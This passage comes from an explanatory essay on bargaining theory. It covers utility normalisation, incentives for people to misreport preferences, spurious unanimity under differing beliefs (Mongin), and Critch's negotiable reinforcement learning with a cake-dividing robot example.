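Normalisation also ignores what people could get without a deal. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, four joint outcomes give two players utilities of (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and without a deal they get (0, 0). Both players' utilities already have the same variance, so the method selects (−1, 3), which has the highest sum. The first player would do better to refuse, so the two would not agree to this outcome voluntarily, though an arbitrator with the power to impose it could accept it.

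### Rewards for misreporting

If Ann falsely says that the film is no better for her than staying at home, range normalisation gives the concert 1.33 and the film only 1, so she gets the concert. Lying also helps her under Nash's bargaining solution, where it raises the chance of the concert from 5/12 to 3/4 and her true expected utility from 6.5 to 8.5. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no efficient way of normalising utilities is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

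A game that Peitler proposes can reduce the problem. Everyone proposes an agreement and claims how good it is for each person, on a scale from 0 (the disagreement point) to 1 (that person's best agreement). If the proposals match, the agreement takes effect. Otherwise, each person in turn can accept or reject the proposal with the highest total of claims. Anyone who rejects it receives exactly the utility claimed for them, while everyone else gets their disagreement utility. Someone whose utility is overstated therefore gets more by rejecting the proposal. An arbitrator can use the game without knowing people's utilities, but the people must know one another's.

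### Agreeing because of contradictory forecasts

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They could agree to go to the concert if it rains and to the film if it stays dry. Ann expects a payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 by her forecast, and Bob expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 by his. Both prefer this plan to Nash's original lottery, which gives Ann an expected payoff of 6.5 and Bob 4.33. If they can make their plans depend on the weather, this plan becomes Nash's solution.

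However, no single forecast supports both preferences. The plan is better than the lottery for Ann only if the chance of rain is above 5/12, and for Bob only if it is below 5/12. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour, some because they expect it to end their traditional way of life and the others because they expect it not to. *Philippe Mongin*, an article in his memory, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

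Mongin argues that an outside observer, such as an organisation that might pay for the bridge, has no reason to follow such a preference, because the observer's reasons have to come from the people's own reasons, which contradict one another. Such cases are very common. Under Leonard Savage's standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, any two people whose probabilities differ and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree spuriously about infinitely many pairs of actions.

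This undermines the Pareto principle when people have different beliefs, and it helps to explain an impossibility theorem that Mongin discusses. Under some technical conditions, an observer who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous strict preference must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The theorem no longer applies if the observer respects unanimity only when people agree about both probabilities and utilities. Mongin still finds this restriction insufficient, because people may share a belief that their combined information would refute, as with the coloured balls in the urn.

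Ann and Bob could reply that they are deciding for themselves and are entitled to bet on the weather. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties in this position, who are choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch proves that a policy is efficient, as each party judges it beforehand, exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine always chooses the action that maximises

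w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Here o is everything the machine has observed, P₁(o) is the probability the first party assigned to those observations, given the machine's past actions, and E₁[U₁ | o] is that party's expected utility given o. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to calculate that party's expected utility, and over time gives more weight to whichever party better predicted what the machine observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

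In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between its two owners. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. One owner is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90 percent sure it will look green. Giving the whole cake to the owner who is right has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 for each owner, compared with 20 for an equal split. If the owners start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving the whole cake to the first owner then has a weighted utility of 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting it. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy, and every policy it can follow is worse for at least one owner.

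After three independent predictions like this one, an owner who was wrong each time would have 1/729 of the other's weight, although that owner's interests would be just as real as before. Both owners would have accepted this risk because each expected the other to be wrong, which is another case of spurious unanimity.

Critch accepts that efficiency alone cannot settle the bargain, because a policy that ignores one party completely can be efficient. The parties still have to negotiate the starting weights, and the policies each would accept depend on what it could achieve without the machine. They may also exaggerate their alternatives or misstate their beliefs to get a better deal.
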